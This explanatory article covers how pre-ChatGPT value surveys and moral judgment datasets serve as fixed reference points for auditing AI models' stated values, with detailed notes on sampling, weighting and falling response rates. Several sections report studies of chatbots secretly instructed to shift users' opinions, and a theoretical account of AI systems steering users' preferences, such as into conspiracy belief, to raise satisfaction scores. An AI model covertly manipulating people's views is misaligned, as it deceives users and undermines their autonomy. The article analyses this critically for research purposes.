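# Human surveys and moral judgment datasets from before 2022 as fixed reference points for the values of AI models

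## The surveys and moral judgment collections in use

A value survey is a questionnaire about what people consider important, right or trustworthy. Social scientists put it to a sample of a population and repeat it every few years to see what has changed. In the early 2020s AI researchers began giving the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and comparing the models' answers with the human ones. The human answers serve as a reference dataset against which researchers judge a model's expressed values, meaning the positions it states when asked, whatever lies behind them. Researchers also use collections of moral judgments that members of the public have made about short stories or dilemmas in this way.

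Much of this material predates the wide use of chatbots. Someone who answered a questionnaire in 2017 cannot have picked up an opinion from ChatGPT, so answers from that time might serve as a fixed point for measuring how models and people have changed since. How well this works depends a good deal on the kind of data and how they were produced.

### From one question to a published percentage

The World Values Survey (WVS), an international project that has covered some 120 countries, uses an instrument, meaning a fixed set of questions and answer options. Question 57 in its questionnaire for 2017 onwards is a well-known question about trust. Interviewers ask whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people", and offer only those two answers. They have to read every question word for word and in order, without rephrasing or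 explaining. They do not read out the code for "don't know" and use it only if the respondent brings it up.

Ideally, survey respondents are a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The World Values Survey's United States fieldwork ran online and by telephone from 28 April to 31 May 2017, and the data file for the country (World Values Survey, 2024) contains 2,596 respondents. Of these, 1,028 (39.6%) thought most people can be trusted, 1,559 (60.1%) thought one needs to be very careful, and nine gave no answer. According to the catalogue entry, these figures are counts of cases in the file and should not be taken to represent the American population.

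King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023), which compares 24 countries on this question, gives a different figure for the United States, 37%. Weighting probably explains the gap, though neither publication sets out the calculation. Leaving out the nine people who gave no answer does not explain it, since that would raise the other figure to 39.7%.

Weighting means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less than one. Design weights correct for unequal chances of selection. CESSDA's *Weights of survey data*, a guide from a consortium of European data archives, defines the design weight as the inverse of a person's probability of being in the sample, so someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance stands for a thousand people. The British part of the WVS needs this correction because the polling company Ipsos, which interviewed 3,056 adults across the United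 Kingdom in 2022, deliberately took extra people in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. England supplied only 54% of the sample but has roughly 84% of the UK's population, while Wales's share of the sample was about three times its share of the population.

A second kind, post-stratification weighting, adjusts the sample to match known characteristics of the population, such as its make-up by sex, age and education. In CESSDA's example, men make up 66% of the sample but 48% of the population, so each man counts as 48/66, or 0.73, of a person and each woman as 52/34, or 1.53. If 45% of those men and 35% of those women trusted most people, the raw share would be 41.6% and the weighted share 39.8%, a shift not much smaller than the American one. In general, if *w* is a respondent's weight and *y* is 1 for "can be trusted" and 0 otherwise, the published share is the sum of *wy* divided by the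 sum of *w*.

The result is an answer distribution, which is the share of the population that chose each option. For the trust question it is 37% against 63% in the United States, 72% against 27% in Norway and 5% against 95% in Indonesia. The same American respondents also rated the importance of religion in their lives, and the unweighted World Values Survey (2024) counts were 33% very important, 24% rather important, 23% not very important and 20% not at all important. A reading is the set of answers that one population gave to an instrument at one date, so the American figures are a 2017 reading.

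### The surveys

The WVS grew out of the European Values Study (EVS). Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the WVS in 1981, and researchers have since repeated it in rounds of fieldwork called waves. AI researchers who cite recent WVS data mostly mean Wave 7 (2017-2022). Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues describe its sampling and translation rules in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0*. The target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship. National teams translate the questionnaire into each language that at least 15% of the population speaks. Countries with more than two million people need an effective sample of 1,200, smaller ones 1,000, and very large or diverse ones such as China and Russia 1,500.

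The rule refers to effective sample size, which is the number of people chosen at random who would provide the same information as the actual sample. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 interviews in a handful of districts provide less information than 1,200 scattered at random. An effective sample of 1,200 gives a margin of error of just under three percentage points either way for a share near one half. That is precise enough to distinguish Norway from Indonesia, but not much use for distinguishing the United Kingdom (46%) from Canada (47%).

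Since 2017 the two projects have divided the work, with the EVS team surveying European countries and the WVS team mostly the rest. Each uses its own questionnaire, but the two share a core of questions. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, the German archive that looks after the European data, combines 97,220 WVS respondents in 66 countries and territories with 59,438 EVS respondents in 36. Ten countries took part in both, so the dataset covers 92 in total. Most respondents spoke to an interviewer face to face, but Japan and New Zealand used postal surveys and Canada used a web survey. The survey mode, meaning how a question reaches the respondent, can also vary within a country. Of the 3,056 people in the UK sample, 1,509 answered in person, 869 online, 592 on paper and 86 over a video call.

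Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, supplies two more sources. The one for US opinion is the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly and who can join only by invitation. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, staff recruited the first members in 2014 by calling random telephone numbers, and since 2018 they have written to random addresses from the postal service's master list. Pew runs one or two surveys a month, often with only half the panel, and from 2016 to early 2024 panelists answered entirely online.

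Abroad, Pew runs the Global Attitudes surveys. The first covered 44 nations between July and October 2002 (Pew Research Center, *Summer 2002 Survey Data*, 2002), and by Pew's own count the project has since reached nearly 650,000 people in 67 countries. Pew's *International Surveys* gives the usual design as a probability sample of at least 1,000 adults per country, interviewed by telephone or face to face, with weights for gender, age and education. Many of the questions concern current affairs, such as views of foreign leaders and of the balance of power, and the answers can change within a year, whereas the WVS focuses more on family, religion and trust.

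The oldest continuous American source is the General Social Survey (GSS), which the sociologist James A. Davis founded. The research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago has conducted it since 1972. NORC's *About the GSS* lists civil liberties, tolerance between groups, morality and national spending among its topics. The survey also adopted questions from earlier polls, so some comparisons cover up to 80 years. The samples are modest. surveycore's *gss_2024*, the documentation for a statistical software package, lists 3,309 respondents in the 2024 round.

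### The moral judgment collections

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The standard version, last revised in July 2008, has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements. A respondent's score for each foundation is the average of its six items. USC Dornsife, the college of the University of Southern California where the psychologist Jesse Graham then worked, reported that his team surveyed 35,000 self-identified liberals and conservatives to build the questionnaire. Anyone can take it on a public website, whereas Pew finds respondents by selecting addresses at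 random.

The remaining collections come from computer science or close to it, and they are large.

- The Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, gathered about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.
- ETHICS, which the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 short examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality, with labels largely from paid online workers.
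- Social Chemistry 101, also from 2020, holds about 292,000 rules of thumb that online workers wrote about everyday situations.
- Scruples, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, pairs 32,000 real-life anecdotes with some 625,000 verdicts, most of them from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.
- The Delphi norm bank, which many of the same researchers assembled in 2021 to train a model called Delphi to make moral judgments, has 1.7 million entries that they compiled from earlier collections, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS among them.

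The Delphi norm bank includes material from Social Chemistry 101, so a model whose answers match both has not passed two independent tests.

### How a language model learns, and how it fills in a questionnaire

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts each next word or word fragment. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because the training text includes lists of questions.

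Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, turns this into something that behaves like an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative replies and mark the better one, and the developers train the model towards the kind of replies people preferred. Opinions can enter the model at every stage. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowd workers who gave feedback and the developers who made the decisions, and none of these groups is a random sample of any population.

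To survey a model, researchers give it the question with the options labelled A, B and so on, and ask for a letter. With many models, they can read the probability that each letter comes next in the text. If A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.1, researchers treat 90% and 10% as the model's answer distribution and compare it with the 37% and 63% of the American public. Where a developer hides the probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The public's distribution records disagreement between people, while the model's records the variability of a single program.

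Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel and put them to nine models. They used polls because experts had chosen the topics and worked on the wording, and the questions were already multiple choice. They also tried telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Republicans, a technique called persona prompting. For international comparisons, Durmus, Nyugen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, repackaged questions from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Each row of their file has a question, its answer options and, for every country, the percentage of respondents who chose each option.

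Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that the surveys were not designed for language models and may not measure in them what they measure in people. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that a model's choice between fixed options may not match its behavior in open conversation, which is how most people use it.

### Why 2022, and where the line blurs

2022 is the dividing line because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Before then, few people outside the technology industry had talked to a language model. But OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, and models from the GPT-3 family were among the nine that Santurkar and colleagues tested. Some machine-written text was therefore already in circulation while survey teams were still collecting responses. That text seems unlikely to have shifted national opinion on trust or religion, but it does mean that most of the data predates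 ChatGPT rather than language models in general.

The label of WVS wave 7 ends in 2022, but the GESIS fieldwork table dates the Indian interviews to between 5 June and 2 July 2023, six to seven months after ChatGPT's release. India was added in April 2024, in what the European Values Study announced as the wave's final update. An older World Values Survey catalogue entry still lists 31 December 2021 as the wave's end date. Anyone who relied on that entry or on the label would mistake the Indian answers for pre-ChatGPT data.

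India is the only country in the wave with interviews after ChatGPT's release. This may have had little effect on the answers, since the interviews were face to face and in Hindi, and probably few respondents had used a chatbot by then. Every other country had finished by September 2022, so a researcher who wants only answers from before ChatGPT can drop India and keep the other 65 countries.

A stricter cutoff at the start of 2022 would exclude more surveys. Czechia, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland, Slovakia, Uruguay and Uzbekistan all did their WVS fieldwork during that year, and Libya's ran into January. The cutoff would also exclude the UK's 46% on the trust question. The joint dataset has EVS results from 2017 or 2018 for Czechia, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Slovakia, but no substitute for the others. It makes sense to date each national survey by its days of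 fieldwork, which GESIS publishes for every country.

Wave 8 of the WVS falls entirely after the 2022 cutoff, since it began in January 2024 according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The GSS and Pew's series began before the cutoff and continue after it. NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025) dates the 2024 GSS interviews to April through December of that year, and Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) draws on interviews in three dozen countries between February and May 2026.

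## The argument for a fixed reference point

The argument for comparing AI models with answers from before ChatGPT has four steps.

1. Using AI can change what people value.
2. Developers tune models to the opinions people hold now. If AI has already changed those opinions, developers are tuning the models partly to AI's own influence.
3. AI cannot have influenced answers that people gave before they used it.
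4. The distance between a model and those older answers therefore reveals drift, even when the public has drifted along with the model.

A comparison with current opinion would miss shared drift entirely, and this is the main attraction of the older data.

For a survey to work as a fixed reference point, its respondents must also resemble the population they represent. Their answers must be comparable with those of models and later respondents. The model must not have learned the survey's published results during training, because it could then repeat them even if it took different positions elsewhere. The questions must still matter to people. Researchers can check all of this, at least in principle, but they can't determine from the data whether a model ought to be close to the public of 2017, because that is a moral question.

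### How far AI shifts opinions

In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side. In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread). The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

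Conversations can have larger effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

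*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far. It found that AI moved opinion by 12.9 points immediately and by 1.9 points five to ten months later (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These experiments dealt with opinions on policy and social issues, and there is less evidence on moral judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a lower rating if theirs was above five and a higher one if it was below. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4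 on average and were at 4.7 two weeks later, while the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then 7.0. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this explanation, but a result from 53 people needs repeating.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used an established questionnaire to measure how much weight people give to things like achievement, security and the welfare of others. Its 200 American participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any value. Compared with participants who only read a fixed AI-written text, those who talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal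 interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The result concerns the values active during a particular decision. Rahman and colleagues distinguish these from a person's lasting priorities, which usually change over years.

In most of this work, the researchers paid people to have a particular conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the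 subject fitted the conversation. The rest had the same chatbot without those instructions, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by one percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation. The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. But even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion.

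Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But they also told their chatbot to be discreet, and eight weeks is short compared with the years someone might use an assistant.

AI can change opinions, but the effects in ordinary use look small, and most of the larger ones fade. A one-point shift would not be visible in the surveys, because with effective samples of 1,200, the margin of error on the difference between two readings is about four points. None of these experiments measured the effect of hundreds of millions of people spending years with a few assistants that lean the same way.

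### When the public and the model move together

Tuning a model to current opinion is a problem even if people sincerely hold that opinion, because an AI system may have led them to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but once he believes in them he always does. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment scores higher by converting him, since it loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every step afterwards. Asking Bob again what he wants will not expose the problem, because he will sincerely ask for more.

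*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a similar loop mathematically. Let *V* be a user's values and *M* the assistant's picture of them. At each step, *M* moves a fraction *λ* of the way towards *V*, becoming *M* + *λ*(*V* − *M*). *V* also changes by *α*(*M* − *V*), in addition to changes from friends, experience and chance. The movements of *M* and *V* towards each other both shrink the gap, so a small gap does not show which of them moved.

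In this model, people use the assistant more when the gap is small. A user and an assistant can therefore stay in close agreement while both lose touch with their surroundings. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The equations show that this could happen, but they aren't evidence that it has.

Suppose that in 2020, 60% of the public approve of some practice X, and a model asked about it repeatedly approves 60% of the time. In 2028 both figures are 75%. The model matches current opinion but differs from the 2020 answers by 15 points, so the old data reveal a change that the new data miss. But neither comparison shows whether the change in public opinion caused the change in the model or the reverse. That depends on how many people would have approved in 2028 without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

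| What happened | Public, 2020 | Public and model, 2028 | Public in 2028 without AI | Model's distance from 2020 answers | AI's effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds and the model followed | 60% | 75% | 75% | 15 points | none |
| The model changed and people followed | 60% | 75% | 60% | 15 points | +15 points |
| Mostly ordinary change, with a push from AI | 60% | 75% | 72% | 15 points | +3 points |
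| AI held opinion in place | 60% | 60% | 75% | 0 points | −15 points |

Carroll and colleagues point out that any claim that an AI system influenced a person needs a baseline. Theirs is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. The 2020 reading provides a different baseline, which is where opinion stood at the start. The two baselines match only if opinion would otherwise have stayed the same, and opinion often changes over eight years.

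The last row is easy to overlook. If an assistant keeps repeating people's old values to them, it may slow a change in those values, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. The model would then match the 2020 answers perfectly, and an auditor relying on those answers would find nothing wrong.

The fourth step of the argument therefore needs weakening. Comparing a new reading with an old one shows change but not its cause. The most convincing way to find the cause is a randomised experiment like that of Velez and colleagues, in which two groups live through the same weeks and news and differ only in their chatbot. If approval of X reached 75% in a group with the assistant and 72% in a group without it, AI would account for three points. But nobody can keep half a country away from AI for eight years, and the people without it would still talk to people who use it.

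When an experiment is impossible, the timing of a change can help identify its cause. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a year of conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages and checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the days the site switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on those days would suggest that the model caused it. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches.

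The result was weaker when Qiu and colleagues followed heavy users individually. All six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. The team calls the evidence early-stage and does not know why the drops occurred. The study also measured which ideas people brought up with a chatbot, rather than directly measuring what they value.

It is similarly unclear whether AI has changed the words people use. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, examined 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts. Words that chatbots favour had become more common, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. This makes it harder to attribute the rise to a change of subject, but Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused it or the language was changing anyway.

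### Two meanings of "fixed" and of "AI-free"

A fixed reference point can be a frozen reading, meaning a set of old answers that researchers go on using unchanged. It can also be a fixed instrument, meaning that the questions stay the same while researchers keep collecting new answers. With both, they can split a model's distance from the old answers into two parts:

(model in 2028 − public in 2020) = (model in 2028 − public in 2028) + (public in 2028 − public in 2020)

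In the example this gives 15 = 0 + 15. If the model were at 80%, it would give 20 = 5 + 15, and only five of the 20 points would separate the model from the public today. The calculation does not identify a cause, but a developer can use it to see whether the model has moved away from the public or with it.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that keeping AI in line with changing attitudes and laws may require asking the affected people again at regular intervals, for instance by a vote. New answers alone would not be enough in Bob's case, because only his earlier answers would show that he used to want something else.

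"AI-free" can mean that no AI wrote the answers or that no AI shaped the opinions behind them. An interviewer who visits people at home in 2028 can be fairly sure that no chatbot is filling in the questionnaire, but has no way to find respondents whom AI has never influenced, even indirectly. Answers from 2017 are free of chatbots in both senses.

It is more accurate to call the 2017 answers pre-chatbot than AI-free. By 2017, recommender systems, programs that learn from people's behaviour what to show them next, already determined much of what people saw online. Carroll and colleagues argue that training such a system to maximise engagement over time gives it an incentive to change its users' preferences. Whether this has happened on a large scale is disputed, and Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of the research on online echo chambers have reached no firm conclusion.

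### Three uses for the distance

The least demanding use of the old survey answers is monitoring. Researchers compare each new version of a model with those answers and publish the result, without changing the model. Because the answers stay the same, if one version differs from them by four points and the next by twelve, the increase must come from the model or from the way the researchers questioned it.

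A developer could instead fine-tune the model to reproduce the old answers. This requires much more confidence that the answers are worth reproducing. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers tune it to the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking at first, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them himself. Training on the answers also makes them useless for monitoring, because a close match then shows only that the training worked.

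A developer might use the pre-2022 human answers to trigger reviews, committing in advance to investigate any model that moves more than, say, ten points away from them on an important question. The investigators may conclude that the model has changed for the worse, that the public has changed too, or that the question is out of date. To justify this use, one only has to accept that a large departure deserves an explanation.

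### Whether past opinion deserves any authority

The moral objection is that people's approval of something does not make it right. Philosophers often call this the gap between "is" and "ought", since a description of what people value does not by itself establish what anyone should value. Past majorities have accepted slavery and the exclusion of women from voting. A model whose values were fixed to match public opinion in 1850 would have defended both, even after the public had changed its mind.

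The rise from 60% to 75% is moral progress if X is marriage between people of different races, but a decline if X is the torture of prisoners, though the distance is 15 points in both cases. In the marriage case, a developer who pulled the model back to 60% would be doing harm. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own mathematics, where changing the story but not the numbers can turn objectionable influence into desirable influence.

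One reply is that auditors can compare a model's answers with the old human answers without requiring the model to imitate them. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) uses World Values Survey answers this way and argues that evaluations should reveal a model's values without prescribing them. On a question about whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours, the answers of the model Johnson tested were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Someone deploying the model in Amsterdam would want to know that, and can decide separately whether it is a fault.

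This argument is a good defence of monitoring and of limits that trigger a review. It does not justify training a model to match the old answers, because choosing a training target is already a judgment about how the model ought to behave.

Another reply is that legitimacy is separate from correctness. Voters can accept an election result as legitimate and still believe the majority chose badly. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people has no mandate to change their minds about X, even if its view is better. *AI Finds A Way* treats the choice of whose values should govern AI as both a democratic and a technical matter. Old answers have some claim to legitimacy because people gave them before the company could influence them.

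But new surveys seem to be a more legitimate guide to the values of AI models than a fixed set of old ones. Democratic authority belongs to people who can still change their minds, and a vote from 2017 does not bind the electorate of 2028. The people who answered the World Values Survey in 2017 also did not think they were deciding how a machine should behave.

Some positions fall in between. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should give some weight to past, present and expected future values. If a developer applied this to the public and weighted 2020 and 2028 equally, the target for X would be 67.5%. However, the survey data could not justify choosing those weights over any others.

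*Constructive Alignment* (2026) focuses on how people come to have their preferences rather than on which preferences to match. If the public came to approve of X through open argument and experience, the 15 points are no reason to pull the model back. But if a company had secretly instructed its assistant to argue for X, people could reasonably object even if X were good.

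## Who answers value surveys, and what falling response rates do

A survey is representative on a question if its respondents' answers match those the whole population would have given. Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, point out that the same sample can be representative on one question but not on another. For example, it might contain the right share of Catholics but far too many people who trust their neighbours.

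How well a survey's respondents match the population depends on coverage (who had any chance of taking part), selection (how researchers picked people from that group) and response (who then agreed to answer). Most of the worry in recent years has been about response, but some value surveys also have problems with coverage and selection that a response rate doesn't reveal.

### Coverage and selection

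The World Values Survey lists only four sub-Saharan African countries for wave 7: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. It samples only people living in private households, so it also excludes prisoners, care home residents and homeless people.

National teams add their own exclusions. According to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, fieldworkers skipped Jeju Island because less than 1% of the population lives there. The Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* describes a sample drawn from the electoral roll, which leaves out anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The New Zealand team also expected older people to be overrepresented among those who replied to its postal questionnaire.

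Pew's American panel covers adults who live outside institutions and can answer in English or Spanish. Pew recruits from an address list that reaches an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*. Coverage can be much less complete in its older international data. In the 2000s, Pew sampled only Cairo and extrapolated the results to all of Egypt, according to Glas and Kostenko (2024) in *We have come a long way*.

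The WVS prefers full probability samples but does not require them. The rules in the World Values Survey (2013) catalogue entry for the waves up to 2008 allow quota sampling where a full probability sample would cost too much. An interviewer with a quota looks for a set number of, say, young women, and can take the ones who are easiest to find. The rules confine this to small areas that the team has chosen at random, so only the choice of neighbourhood is random. For wave 7, the World Values Survey still describes a full probability sample only as "preferable".

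Social Weather Stations' *World Values Survey 7* (2020), a polling firm's technical report on the Philippine survey of December 2019, describes the fieldwork in unusual detail. Interviewers went to randomly chosen households and tried twice to interview the selected adult. If that failed, they continued along the route until they had ten interviews in the village. Of the 1,200 interviews, 470 came from the original households and 730 from replacements. The WVS rules for earlier waves forbade replacements in full probability samples. In 1,065 cases the selected adult was away or unavailable, so the sample probably leans towards people who spend more time at home.

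The firm reports a response rate of 45%, with 39% for men and 54% for women. The finished sample still had exactly 600 of each, so a balanced sample doesn't prove that men and women responded at equal rates. The 45% excludes 506 households where interviewers never established whether anyone eligible lived there. Counting those as nonresponse, as Pew does, would lower the rate to 38%.

### How nonresponse distorts a result

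Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. Let *y* be a person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *p* be the probability that this person responds when asked. In a large sample, the share of respondents who say yes is the population mean of *p* × *y* divided by the population mean of *p*. The covariance of *y* and *p*, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, is the mean of *p* × *y* minus the product of the two separate means. Substituting one into the other gives:

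respondents' mean = population mean + covariance(*y*, *p*) / mean(*p*)

The last term is the bias. If people's answers are unrelated to their willingness to respond, the covariance is zero and even a very low response rate causes no bias. The statistician Jelke Bethlehem published this formula in 1988, and *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) starts from it.

If a population of 10,000 is evenly split over a proposal, and 4% of supporters but only 2% of opponents respond to a survey, the sample will have 200 supporters and 100 opponents. The survey will then estimate support at 67% instead of 50%. In the formula, the covariance is 0.005 and the mean response probability is 0.03, so the error is 0.167, or about 17 points.

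Now suppose the rates are 60% and 30%. Then 3,000 supporters and 1,500 opponents respond, and measured support is again 67%. The response rates are fifteen times higher, but the error is the same because supporters are still twice as likely to answer. Even if supporters are only 22% more likely to respond than opponents, measured support is 55%, and if they are 13% more likely, it is 53%.

A high response rate limits the error that nonresponse can cause. In a population split evenly between supporters and opponents, if 90% respond, the worst case is that every supporter answers but only 80% of opponents do, which puts measured support at 56%. If only 3% respond, they could all be supporters.

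The effect of a falling response rate depends on what stays constant. In the example, it was the ratio between the two camps. Jabkowski and colleagues hold constant a weak correlation (0.1) between a person's answer and whether that person takes part. On an evenly split question, a fall in response from 56% to 43% then raises the error from about four points to almost six. By the same arithmetic, the error at 3% response would be 28 points, and even a correlation of 0.01 would produce an error of nearly three points. So a survey with very low response is accurate only if participation is almost completely unrelated to the answers, and only a check against outside data can show whether that is the case.

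### What weighting repairs

Suppose half the population has a degree, and 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates think most people can be trusted. The true figure for the whole population is then 55%. If graduates are twice as likely to respond to a survey, its unweighted result is 60%, and weighting by education brings it back to 55%.

But suppose instead that trusting people are twice as likely to respond, whatever their education. Among respondents, 82% of graduates and 57% of everyone else are then trusting. Weighting by education gives an overall figure of 70%, still 15 points too high, because weights correct the balance between groups but not the differences within a group between people who respond and those who don't.

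Pollsters can try to weight on traits more closely related to nonresponse bias. Pew now adjusts its panel for volunteering, religion, party, internet use and how people voted in 2024, as well as for the usual age, sex, race and education. Pollsters can't weight directly on the answers to most questions about values, because no official statistic records how many people trust strangers or think divorce is justifiable.

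Correcting one imbalance can also worsen another. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues (2017), in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, found that Pew's 2016 telephone polls included too many volunteers. Among white respondents, 55% of volunteers leaned Republican, compared with 45% of non-volunteers. Giving volunteers less weight would therefore have lowered the Republican share of telephone samples, some of which already overstated support for Hillary Clinton.

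Precision also falls. Pew's August 2026 survey had 5,166 respondents, but its margin of error of 1.6 points corresponds to an effective sample of about 3,750.

### How far response has fallen

That August 2026 survey has two very different response rates. Of the 5,602 panelists Pew invited, 92% answered. But only 12% of the people Pew originally approached had responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplying the four figures gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, which is the rate to use when judging how well the panel might represent the country.

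The panel's pre-2022 surveys started from a similarly narrow base. Pew recruited its first panelists by telephone, and the response rate for its telephone polls had fallen from 37% in 1996 to about 9% by 2012.

European surveys get much higher response rates, but theirs are falling too. The European Social Survey (ESS) has measured attitudes across the continent every two years since 2002, and Jabkowski and colleagues put its average response rate at 61% at the start and 51% in 2018. The EVS response rate fell from 65% in 1999 to 49% in 2017. People's willingness to take part has probably fallen further than these rates, because *Response Rates in the European Social Survey* (Beullens, Loosveldt and colleagues, 2018) describes how fieldwork teams tried to make up for the decline with payments, advance letters and more visits.

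The averages don't show how much response rates differ between countries. The European Social Survey's *Data Collection* reports rates for face-to-face interviews ranging from the low 20s to the low 70s percent. Nine countries switched to web and paper questionnaires during the pandemic, and *A Comparison of Non-Response Patterns over Time* (Lynn and Xena, 2023) compares their response rates before and after.

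| Country | ESS round 8 (from 2016) | Round 9 (from 2018) | Round 10 (2020-22, web and paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 68% | 54% | 38% |
| Poland | 70% | 61% | 38% |
| Austria | 53% | 51% | 32% |
| Cyprus | not compared | 55% | 15% |
| Sweden | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Germany | 31% | 28% | 37% |

The last column reflects the change of method as well as people's willingness to respond, but response rates in Spain and Poland had already fallen by 14 and 9 points in a single round of face-to-face interviews.

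Lynn and Xena also compared response rates across groups. In Germany's round 9, 29% of citizens responded, compared with 16% of non-citizens. In Spain, the rate was 62% among people aged 15 to 24 and 44% among those over 75. Such patterns mostly persisted after the switch to web and paper. Lynn and Xena warn, however, that characteristics like age and region are mostly only weakly related to attitudes and values, so a sample's age profile could stay the same even if libertarians, for example, stopped responding.

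### Whether lower response has meant more bias

The largest study of this question is reassuring. Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 surveys from the ESS, the EVS and two other European projects between 1999 and 2020. They measured bias using married couples who live alone together, because the true share of women in these households is known. It is half (same-sex couples are too few to matter much), so about half the respondents from them should be women. If the share is 56%, husbands were harder to recruit than wives.

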